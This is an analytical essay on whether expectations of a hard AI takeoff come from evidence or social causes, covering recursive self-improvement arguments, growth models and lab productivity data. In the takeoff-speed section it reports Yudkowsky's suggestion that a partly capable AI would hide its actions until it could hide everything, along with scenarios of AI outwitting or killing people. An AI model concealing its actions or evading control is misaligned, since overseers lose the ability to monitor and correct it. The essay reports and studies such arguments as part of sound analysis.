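# Is belief in a hard AI takeoff social or evidential? How to test the two explanations

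## Hard takeoff and two ways of explaining belief in it

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days to months, too fast for society to respond as it happens. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The usual explanation for how this would happen is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then make further improvements faster. Some critics think people come to expect a hard takeoff because of the group they belong to. People who expect one instead cite arguments about economic growth and about how minds work.

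Writers define a hard takeoff differently. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, contrasted a soft takeoff, which takes years and may have no agreed beginning or end, with a hard one, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three speeds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A four-month takeoff would be moderate for Bostrom and too slow to be hard for Vinge, yet it would leave legislatures and courts almost no time to act. Defining a hard takeoff as one that takes days to months reflects this practical concern.

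Even a slow takeoff would be quick by ordinary standards. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, suggests in its textbook that economic output might grow by 10 to 30 percent a year during one before accelerating further, compared with roughly 3 percent for the world economy today. Such a takeoff counts as slow because engineers would still have time to correct faults they find in their safety methods before much more powerful systems arrive.

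A takeoff can be fast even if it is continuous, meaning that each system is only a little better than the last. If these small improvements come ever more quickly, they can still take AI from human level to far beyond it in a few months. A fast takeoff also doesn't have to be a surprise, since years of visible progress could precede it.

### From Good to Bostrom

People expected runaway technological progress before computers existed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this expectation to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble a vertical line by 2025. The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to 1965 by later writers) defined an ultraintelligent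 machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, the better one could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen, because each redesign might take longer than the one before.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave another reason to expect a fast takeoff. Humans can run simulations in their heads, he argued, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which has to try each idea out in the world. Machines that ran the same simulations at much higher speeds would open a comparable gap over humans. Vinge thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it. He also wrote that if he was wrong because single neurons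 compute far more than most scientists believed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never come.

The phrase "hard takeoff" became important in arguments about AI through a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Dai and Crowley) records their exchanges on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and on a stage in June 2011. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that an AI that rewrites its own thinking will either run out of improvements quickly or go "FOOM", his word for an explosive rise. He thought a gradual rise was unlikely because it would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He declined to put numbers on the path, and a reader objected that without numbers he could not rule out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky replied that someone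 who cannot predict the path can still judge how narrow a range of paths would look gradual to humans. His reply depends on the judgement that this range is narrow, which he did not support with figures. Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he reframed the subject as a question about the returns on reinvested intelligence and listed it as an open problem.

Bostrom's book brought the idea to general readers. He asked how long the rise would take if AI reached human level, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one. His argument rests on a simple growth model, in which the rate of improvement is the effort going into AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. The writer who summarised the chapter for the reading group did not think the argument held, and asked members whether the summary had been unfair to it.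 On the other side, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano revisited and extended Hanson's case for gradual change in a 2018 post.

### Four separate claims

People often conflate four claims: that superintelligence is possible, that it is near, that the takeoff will be fast, and that the outcome will be catastrophic. The writers who shaped the idea all accepted that superintelligence is possible but differed on the other three claims. The table includes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Vinge listed as a writer of soft-takeoff scenarios. Fisher and Severini report the dates for Kurzweil and Bostrom.

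| | Timing | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | More likely than not before 2000 | An "explosion" of unstated length | Human survival depends on building the machine, which must stay docile |
| Vinge | Between 2005 and 2030 | Hard takeoff plausible, perhaps likely | Reasons for hope if soft, few if hard |
| Kurzweil | Mid-2040s | Soft | Humans and machines merge |
| Bostrom | Human-level AI by mid-century, perhaps much sooner | Fast or moderate more likely than slow | A possible threat to humanity |

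The date by which Good expected an ultraintelligent machine has passed without one. This is evidence against his timeline, but it doesn't show how fast such a machine would improve once built.

Other combinations are easy to find. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a critic of Bostrom agrees that superhuman AI is quite likely, even if it takes decades or a century, but argues against a fast takeoff. The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, whom Fisher and Severini place among the strongest skeptics, attacked the possibility of a non-biological mind, so the question of speed hardly arises for them. One member of the reading group on Bostrom's book imagined a disaster without superintelligence, in which an AI excels only at warfare or financial trading and outwits the people who try to stop it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts change too fast for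 existing institutions, but it also discusses problems well beyond loss of control, including the legal rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space.

Some authors deliberately keep the claims separate. In a review for newcomers, Muehlhauser (2012) asked how likely an intelligence explosion is and, separately, what would follow from it. For Fisher and Severini, the question of whether human-level AI would transform society comes before whether it would help or harm.

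The separation matters because much of the evidence about belief concerns timing or catastrophe, and little concerns speed. Pollsters commonly ask when AI will match humans, or how likely it is to cause human extinction. Someone can think extinction is likely but expect the transition to take thirty years, or expect a takeoff that finishes within a week and ends well. Answers to either question are therefore only indirect evidence of belief in a hard takeoff. Anyone who uses them has to state which claim the respondents were judging, and anyone who calls people "believers" or "skeptics" has to state which claim they believe or doubt.

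### The groups in the dispute

The rationalist community grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on Overcoming Bias and its successor, the website LessWrong. Its members try to reason better by using probability theory and research on human error. Effective altruism is a related movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. Many of them rank AI risk among the most important causes. Critics who offer a social explanation usually have these two communities in mind.

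Staff at AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind see new systems before anyone else, so they have evidence that outsiders lack. Their income also depends on the expectation that those systems will matter. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, accused some AI executives of warning about danger in order to obtain regulation that would shut out competitors.

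Academic machine-learning researchers know the technology but don't necessarily move in the same social circles as the first two communities. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel observed that the vast majority of researchers in universities and industry were deeply skeptical of Kurzweil's vision. By May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited machine-learning researchers, had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The statement is about catastrophe, so signing it doesn't show what a person thinks about takeoff speed.

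Economists look at output, wages and productivity. Fisher and Severini report that they disagree. Daron Acemoglu limited his forecast to ten years and expected modest effects, while others concluded that human-level AI could transform productivity within decades. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions that were resolved within months or a few years. Most have no special training in AI.

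The groups overlap. Hanson is an economist who debated Yudkowsky on a founding blog of the rationalist community, and some laboratory employees are effective altruists. This overlap can also distort surveys, because a poll of experts may partly measure the views of a single circle of acquaintances. Bostrom relied on polls of AI experts for the dates he gives, and Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run.

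### Two explanations and three questions

A social explanation attributes a belief to the believer's group, status, incentives or companions. For example, professing the belief may signal loyalty or intelligence, or the believer may know few people who would criticize it. An evidential explanation attributes the belief to the arguments and observations the person responded to. Both kinds of explanation apply equally to disbelief. An economist may dismiss a hard takeoff because growth data show no sign of one, or because colleagues would laugh at the idea.

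The two explanations account differently for the polls behind Bostrom's dates. On the evidential explanation, researchers who understand the field reached similar estimates because the state of the field supports them. Fisher and Severini suspect instead that the ideas of Vinge and Kurzweil had already spread through the AI community, so that Bostrom got those ideas back from the polls with the authority of expert opinion. The makeup of the sample gives their suspicion some support. But Fisher and Severini do not measure how many respondents had absorbed the ideas, or whether those respondents had accepted them because of the arguments. Without such a measurement, the polls fit either explanation.

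Many real cases will involve both social and evidential causes. A student may first hear of the intelligence explosion from friends, then read Hanson's objections and decide that they fail. Temperament also plays a part. Hinton has attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed", which is neither a social cause nor an argument. Fisher and Severini's main thesis is that background assumptions about history matter too, such as whether technological growth tends to accelerate or level off. They hold that such questions have no scientific answer, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who believed that growth levels off, predicted in 2005 that internet use would settle at around 72 percent, but in the United States it has since reached about 92 percent. Observation can count against an assumption about growth, at least in a particular case, and a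 person who revises the assumption in response behaves as the evidential explanation predicts.

Why a person holds a belief, whether the belief is justified (whether the person has good enough reasons for it), and whether it is true are separate questions. A child who learns from a teacher that the Earth is billions of years old has a belief with a social origin that is also justified and true. A careful engineer in 1965 might have had respectable reasons to expect an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and still have been wrong. Someone who professes belief in a hard takeoff only to please friends has a poor reason for the belief, but the takeoff might still happen. Inferring from the motive alone that it will not happen is an example of the genetic fallacy.

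Biographies, surveys and conduct help to show why people believe in a hard takeoff. To judge whether their belief is justified, we have to examine their arguments and how they handled objections. Only facts about AI and its development can settle whether a hard takeoff will occur.

### Credence, prior and likelihood ratio

A credence is a degree of confidence, written as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). The claims about timing and speed need separate credences because two people can disagree sharply about both and still give the same credence to the combination. Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.8 that human-level AI will arrive by 2040, and a credence of 0.1 that a hard takeoff will follow if it does. Ben's credences are 0.1 and 0.8 respectively. Each multiplies the two and gets 0.08 for human-level AI by 2040 followed by a hard takeoff.

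A prior is the credence a person holds before seeing new evidence, and no evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero. Good, a Bayesian statistician, took care never to set a prior at zero. According to Gizmodo, he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from any new data.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over its rival. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. To update, one multiplies the prior odds by this ratio:

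new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Carla, who believes in a hard takeoff, lowers her credence in it after a year of disappointing AI results. Suppose also that 60 percent of people who believe mainly because of evidence would do the same, compared with 20 percent of people who believe mainly because of their group. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3, in favour of the evidential explanation. An observer who began with even odds between the two explanations moves to odds of 3 to 1, a credence of 0.75 that Carla's belief was mainly evidential. A more suspicious observer who began at 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, moves to 3 to 9, a credence of 0.25. The observers still disagree after applying the same likelihood ratio because their priors differed.

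Some observations are about equally likely under both explanations (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so they can't help either observer choose between them. For example, Carla might own a shelf of books about superintelligence because she wanted to examine the arguments or because all her friends had read them.

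## The economic and cognitive arguments for and against a hard takeoff

On the evidential explanation, people expect a hard takeoff because particular arguments convinced them. Most versions of the argument have three premises. The first is that AI systems can do the intellectual work of improving AI, so each improvement can help produce the next. The second is that software is easy to copy and can run faster than a brain, so the amount of this work can grow much faster than a human workforce. The third is that the returns on this work don't fall so quickly that progress stalls. Each premise has a serious objection. The dispute about returns matters most, because a small difference in returns is enough to reverse the conclusion.

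### Reinvesting intelligence in AI

Good assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater skill at designing machines. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers made this assumption more precise. His proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, so a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its predecessor would be at least 10 percent better at designing its successor. Chalmers supported the thesis only briefly, with the example that Alan Turing was somewhat better at design than the average person, yet he designed the computer while the average person designed hardly anything of importance.

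The philosopher David Thorstad criticises this argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. According to Riley Harris's summary, Thorstad objects that the Turing example supports the thesis only at one point, whereas a runaway process needs it to hold throughout. He also thinks Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they did not design the first computer. These criticisms leave Chalmers's thesis without much support, but they don't refute it. A hard takeoff also needs less than the full thesis, since the gains only have to last until AI is far beyond human ability.

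Yudkowsky looked for firmer evidence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). While arguing with Christiano online about takeoff speeds in 2021, he described his method as starting from a historical observation and working out the lowest return on cognitive investment that could explain it. His main observation is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and it shaped human ancestors for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another. Yet the resulting brain could also learn the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed to build a nuclear plant. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in design can make a mind capable in many fields at once, and that AI developers may come across such a change.

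Hanson reads the same history differently. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he described intelligence as a large collection of tools, none fully general. He read the research on human uniqueness as showing that language and cultural evolution came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear difference in its architecture. Yudkowsky can accept that the improvements were modest, since his argument depends on small changes having large effects. The main question is how much of the effect came from the brain itself and how much from culture, which many people built up over thousands of years. If most of it came from culture, then no single improvement in brain design was enough to let humans build nuclear plants, and the analogy with AI is weaker. Hanson said that evidence such as important architectural differences between human and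 primate brains could change his mind.

### Copies, speed and the rest of the economy

Yudkowsky expects AI systems to read their own source code, copy themselves and run experiments on the copies, none of which humans can do. The number of copies that could run at once depends on the hardware. One commenter on Harris's summary assumed, for the sake of argument, that human-level thought takes a tenth of the capacity of an H100, a widely used AI chip, and can run at five times human speed. A data centre with 100,000 such chips could then do the thinking of a million people, for example by running 200,000 workers who each think five times as fast as a human. Nobody knows the true figures, but the example shows why believers expect research effort to jump once AI can do research.

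Such a workforce would still need to test its ideas by training models, which takes computing power, or compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which researchers spend four thinking and writing code and six waiting for experiments. A million fast workers could cut the four weeks to almost nothing, but the project would still take six weeks. They would save more time if they could use their extra thinking to choose better experiments and run fewer of them.

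Hanson objected in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that firms and laboratories copy, buy and combine one another's tools, so he expected ability to grow across many organisations at once. On this view, a project that improves its own software still relies on thousands of outside innovations, and rivals soon adopt many of the project's innovations. This is a good reason to doubt that one AI would overtake everyone else, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI as a whole could improve very fast, because tools that spread quickly also speed up everyone's research.

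### Lumpy and smooth progress

Hanson also has a more general argument about how lumpy progress is, meaning whether it comes in a few large steps or many small ones. He told AI Impacts that most innovation consists of many small improvements, with an occasional bigger one. One of his examples is that the speed and energy efficiency of the best locomotives have risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. Another is that the most cited academic papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations, and the pattern looks the same in every field.

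Lumpiness determines how much warning people would get. Suppose the average time until advanced AI is two centuries. If it depends on a single breakthrough that could come at any time, it has about a 0.5 percent chance of arriving next year. If it depends on many small steps, it will take two centuries, give or take perhaps 10 percent, and people will see it coming. Hanson did not rule out Yudkowsky's scenario but thought its supporters overestimated its probability. His evidence from citations is rather indirect, since citations measure an idea's influence on other researchers, and an idea with ordinary influence might still make a machine much more capable.

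Christiano's argument for continuous progress also implies that there would be a warning before any AI has enormous effects. In his 2018 post, he argued that a slightly weaker AI would come first and would already have large effects. As an economic test, he predicted that world output will double over a four-year period, growing about 19 percent a year, before it first doubles within a single year. The test does not cover how fast AI improves after the four-year doubling.

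In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He accepted that weaker systems would come first but denied that their effects would be proportionate to their abilities. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, its builders had one that almost did. Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of human "brain tech", by his estimate, but less than a tenth of the human effect on the environment. Institutions can also limit the effects of weaker systems. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour changes little while regulators take months to approve the result. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing also has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts.

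As Yudkowsky presents it, Christiano's reply about chimpanzees is that evolution was not selecting for generally useful minds, whereas AI developers are trying to build them and so should benefit from partial successes along the way. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because a difference in circumstances shows only that progress might be smooth, not that it will be. He did concede that systems that learn shallow patterns from huge amounts of data, such as OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, followed a somewhat smoother path than evolution did. Today's leading language models descend from that design, but their developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Yudkowsky considered MuZero, a game-playing program trained this way, a different case, so his concession may cover only part of how current systems improve.

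Yudkowsky and Hanson both cite AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. Yudkowsky argued that it contained little new technology and still broke the trend in Go performance. Hanson agreed that it was a jump, but no bigger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. They accept the same facts about AlphaGo but disagree about whether a jump in one game is a good guide to a jump in general ability.

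### Diminishing returns

Smooth progress can still accelerate, so these arguments about lumps don't settle how fast AI would improve. Thorstad's main argument is that research has diminishing returns, and his best example is Moore's law, the observation that hardware capacity doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry kept this up between 1971 and 2014 only by investing vastly more money and labour. According to one leading estimate that Harris reports, research productivity fell eighteen-fold over the period, as the easier discoveries ran out. Bostrom had assumed that roughly constant effort produced the doublings. If that were true, any extra effort from smarter machines would shorten the time to the next doubling, and each faster doubling would lead to another. Thorstad's correction removes this support for an intelligence explosion.

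Thorstad also doubts that better hardware yields proportionately more intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. A study he cites found that exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. He adds that any component that is hard to improve could hold back the rest, and that physical and financial limits would eventually slow progress.

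Some commenters on Harris's summary thought this missed the point. One argued that in standard economic models, growth keeps accelerating if AI can do most useful work and firms can turn their output into more AI workers, even if new ideas keep getting harder to find. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive. Thorstad considers a hard takeoff an extraordinary claim and asks its supporters for evidence strong enough to outweigh the reasons for doubt. Another commenter argued that bottlenecks had not prevented superhuman play at chess and Go. But board games are a weak comparison because a program can improve at them without waiting for new chips or slow experiments.

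The commenter who cited economic models was right that diminishing returns are compatible with acceleration. Acceleration depends on whether research effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find, and a simple model makes this condition precise.

### A growth model of AI research

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how little compute it needs to reach a given performance. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Let *R* be research input, meaning the total effort that goes into better software. The model, which the economist Charles Jones developed for innovation in general, is:

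growth rate of A = k × A^(−b) × R^l

Here *k* is a constant, and the exponent *b* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With b = 0.5, the same research input produces half the growth rate once software is four times better. The exponent *l* measures how much additional research helps. With l = 0.6, doubling the research input raises the growth rate by only about 52 percent, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work.

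While humans do the research, *R* rises only as fast as laboratories can hire people and buy equipment. Now suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many artificial researchers. *R* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = k × A^(l−b)

Growth accelerates only if the ratio *r* = *l*/*b* is greater than 1. In a period of steady growth, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research input.

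Suppose two analysts agree that *b* is 0.5 but disagree about *l*. The first thinks *l* is 0.6, so *r* is 1.2. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(−0.1), or about 93 percent, as long as the one before. Because the times keep shrinking by the same proportion, infinitely many doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first. The second analyst thinks *l* is 0.4, so *r* is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last. The table shows their predictions if the first doubling took one month.

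| | l = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | l = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 93% | 107% |
| Time for 10 doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 7.5 months | 14 months |
| Time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold gain) | 11 months | 42 months |
| Time for endless doublings | 15 months | Never completed |

Physical limits would stop any real system from doubling endlessly. The table also shows that *r* alone doesn't determine whether a takeoff is hard. If the first doubling took a year, even the analyst with *r* at 1.2 would wait seven and a half years for a thousandfold gain. If it took a week, the analyst with *r* at 0.8 would expect the same gain in just over three months. The model doesn't specify how fast the process starts or how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence, so someone who predicts a hard takeoff needs a view on both.

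The size of the disagreement about the takeoff favours neither explanation. Two careful people could easily differ by 0.2 about *l* after reading the same studies, so a large disagreement need not have a social cause. But if the evidence permits values of *r* on both sides of 1, people can also adopt whichever value their colleagues favour without making any obvious mistake.

The model also clarifies Thorstad's example of Moore's law. Hardware capacity doubled every two years, or between 21 and 22 times from 1971 to 2014. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold while the pace of doubling held steady, so research input rose eighteen-fold, or slightly more than four doublings. These figures imply an *r* of about 5 for chips. An industry can thus have severely diminishing returns and still be far above the threshold of 1. Humans did the research, and better chips did little to increase their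 number, so chips did not improve explosively.

This makes Thorstad's doubts about turning better technology into more intelligence the stronger part of his case. Let *s* be the percentage by which research input rises when software quality rises by 1 percent. In the example of the two analysts, *s* was assumed to be 1. In general, growth accelerates only if r × s is greater than 1. An *s* of just over 0.2 is enough if *r* is 5, but *s* must exceed 0.83 if *r* is 1.2.

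### Limits from compute, data and narrow ability

Both *r* and *s* can change over time. Cunningham and colleagues show how acceleration could begin and then fade, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they cut that process's compute to almost nothing, overall efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on the other process. Some components also have a natural limit. Code that already runs at half the speed a chip allows can become at most twice as fast.

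Better software may also be of no use without more compute. Researchers cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that algorithms for the main phase of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues set capability equal to the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *A* is software quality and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising *A* further has no effect unless compute also increases. In this case, software alone could not produce a hard takeoff, because building data centres takes longer than a few months.

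They also give a more favourable reading of the same finding. Laboratories have added compute every year, so their researchers have had reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. Automated researchers with a fixed amount of compute might look for other methods and find them. Past data can't show how many such methods exist, because few people have had a reason to search for them.

Training data is another possible bottleneck. One researcher thinks that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering of text from the internet. Filtering may give only a one-time boost, though AI systems might help design new training tasks. An AI could also become extremely good at making training code run faster, where a computer can check the result within minutes, but remain mediocre at work that is harder to check. Software would then improve faster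 and faster without producing a superintelligence.

A stalled software loop would not rule out rapid progress. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe two further loops, in which AI also improves chip technology or the whole chain of chip production. They expect these loops to start more gradually but think they could become very fast later. Political obstacles could slow both loops, because they need new factories and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

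It is also unclear how far software could improve before reaching its limits. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimated this partly by asking various people how much more efficient than the brain software could become. One co-author later called these estimates especially speculative and agreed that the range should be much wider, with more probability on very dramatic outcomes. A wider range would also put more probability on small gains, unless there is a reason to extend it only upwards.

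### Estimates of the returns

Several researchers have estimated *r* from the history of software. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, review estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. In all three fields, the estimates give a substantial probability that *r* is above 1, so expecting acceleration is compatible with the data. But Ho and Whitfill consider the data weak and the models misspecified, and conclude that experiments would be the best way to make progress.

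Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied the same question in a 2025 report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Cunningham and colleagues cite it, along with earlier work, for the finding that better software does not speed up further software progress if the research workforce stays the same size. The growth model predicts this whenever *b* is above zero. Acceleration would have to come from AI systems adding to the research effort.

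It is hard to tell how much staff and compute each contribute to AI progress, partly because laboratories increase them together. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to separate their effects using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. If researchers can easily make do with fewer experiments, a large workforce of AI researchers could speed up progress with the computers it already has. Otherwise, those AI researchers would soon have to wait for experimental results. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

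Cunningham and colleagues made their own rough calculation. They assumed that software efficiency and research input have both been tripling each year, which gives an *r* of 1, exactly on the threshold. Whether progress accelerates then depends on *s*. To gauge *s*, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many AI tests. In their data, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would also have to double research productivity, an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

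One estimate of the actual effect compares two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which is about as strong as Opus 4.8, had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the feedback loop is a little over half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires. Reaching that threshold would take an almost twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

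Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so the loop may be weaker still. But the 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, and the newest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Two of the co-authors work at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems. Their short note about the paper, METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), calls the calculation very loose and says they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

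The result also depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. The paper cites another estimate of a tenfold gain per year, covering all stages of training. Using that figure instead of the tripling makes *r* about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to around 7 percent per point. The observed 9 percent would then be enough, and AI progress would already be accelerating on its own. But *r* could also be lower than the paper estimates. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding systems internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this means research input has been growing faster than the paper assumes, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher. Two economists using the paper's equation and sources could therefore disagree about whether an acceleration has begun.

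### Measurements from inside the laboratories

Since 2025, laboratories have published more about how they use AI in their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a progression from people writing code by hand, to chatbots supplying short snippets, to agents writing and editing whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite two measurements from it. Anthropic engineers each added roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

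These figures are hard to convert into a rate of AI progress. Extra lines of code may be worth less than earlier ones, and an engineer who writes code eight times as fast may still wait as long for an experiment. Self-reported productivity gains also vary and may be inaccurate. In METR's survey of technical workers, respondents said AI had made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, well short of the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. An influential METR study of software developers in early 2025 measured the effect directly and found that AI slowed them down. The tools have improved greatly since then, so that result is weak evidence about current systems, but it is a reason to be cautious about estimates based on workers' impressions.

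Daily spending on coding agents by OpenAI's median researcher also rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about 150 dollars in June and about 600 dollars by late August, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). This suggests that OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable. However, spending is an input to research, and it would rise in the same way if the agents saved researchers a lot of tedious work but contributed few new ideas.

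The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, allows a more direct measurement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* (2026), 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work, or around $2,500, for each 1 percent gain in speed, though METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

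METR then gave six AI models the same task, starting from the March 2026 record, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. At the human rate of progress per dollar, that sum would buy about 4 percent more speed. The models made only small contributions. The test was demanding because people had already optimised the starting code heavily, so the remaining improvements were hard to find. But an intelligence explosion would require AI to keep finding improvements after the easy ones have gone.

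*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest by quickly picking the low-hanging fruit and leaving the higher branches to people. A laboratory that adopts such an agent sees an impressive burst of progress, which then fades unless later agents can reach higher fruit. At first, this burst looks the same as the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. The two would diverge over the following months, because diminishing returns would slow the burst, while an *r* × *s* above 1 would keep shortening the time between improvements.

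We can't yet distinguish these with existing measurements. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper on the same threshold, points out that current evaluations measure separate parts of the loop but do not identify how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. The growth model represents this effect as *s*, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence about it. They suggest a randomised trial in which some researchers work with a more capable model than others.

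## Social explanations of belief and of disbelief

The evidence about AI research permits opposite conclusions about a hard takeoff, so something other than evidence may determine which one people reach. Critics have proposed several causes: a wish to signal something about oneself, a lack of contact with dissenters, financial and career interests, a need that religion once met, prejudice against AIs as outsiders, and assumptions about technology that people absorb from their field.

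Each proposal is a causal claim, so to be useful it has to specify whom the cause affects, how it changes their beliefs, and what we would observe if it did. We also have to be able to detect the cause without knowing what the person thinks about AI. For example, if Carla believes in a hard takeoff because her friends praise her for it, we can look for the praise. But a critic who attributes her belief to fanaticism is only describing it more harshly if the belief is the only sign that she is a fanatic.

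### The charge that believers assume superintelligence

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport criticised an interview in which Yudkowsky discussed his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the journalist Ezra Klein. Newport was astonished that Yudkowsky explained why superintelligence would be disastrous without first explaining how anyone would build it. He compared this to lecturing a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus when nobody has a realistic plan for cloning one. He wrote that the coming of superintelligence is "an article of faith" in some AI safety circles.

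Newport also suggested how this came about. In the early 2000s, several overlapping subcultures formed around using very rational thinking to improve oneself or the world. Some of their members argued from expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be, that a sufficiently terrible event deserves attention even if it is very unlikely. Rogue AI became one of their main topics, but only as a hypothetical. After ChatGPT appeared, as best Newport could tell, many of them began to assume that superintelligence would arrive. In his account, they had thought about the danger for so long that they could not resist feeling vindicated, and the new belief let them see themselves as potential saviours of humanity.

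Newport attributes the supposed change to a flattering role that years of work had prepared people to accept. Because he also dates the change, we can compare his account with what people wrote before ChatGPT. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who told Christiano in 2021 that he expected fairly ordinary economic growth until an AI killed everyone. It may fit less prominent members better, but Newport quotes nothing they wrote before or after the change.

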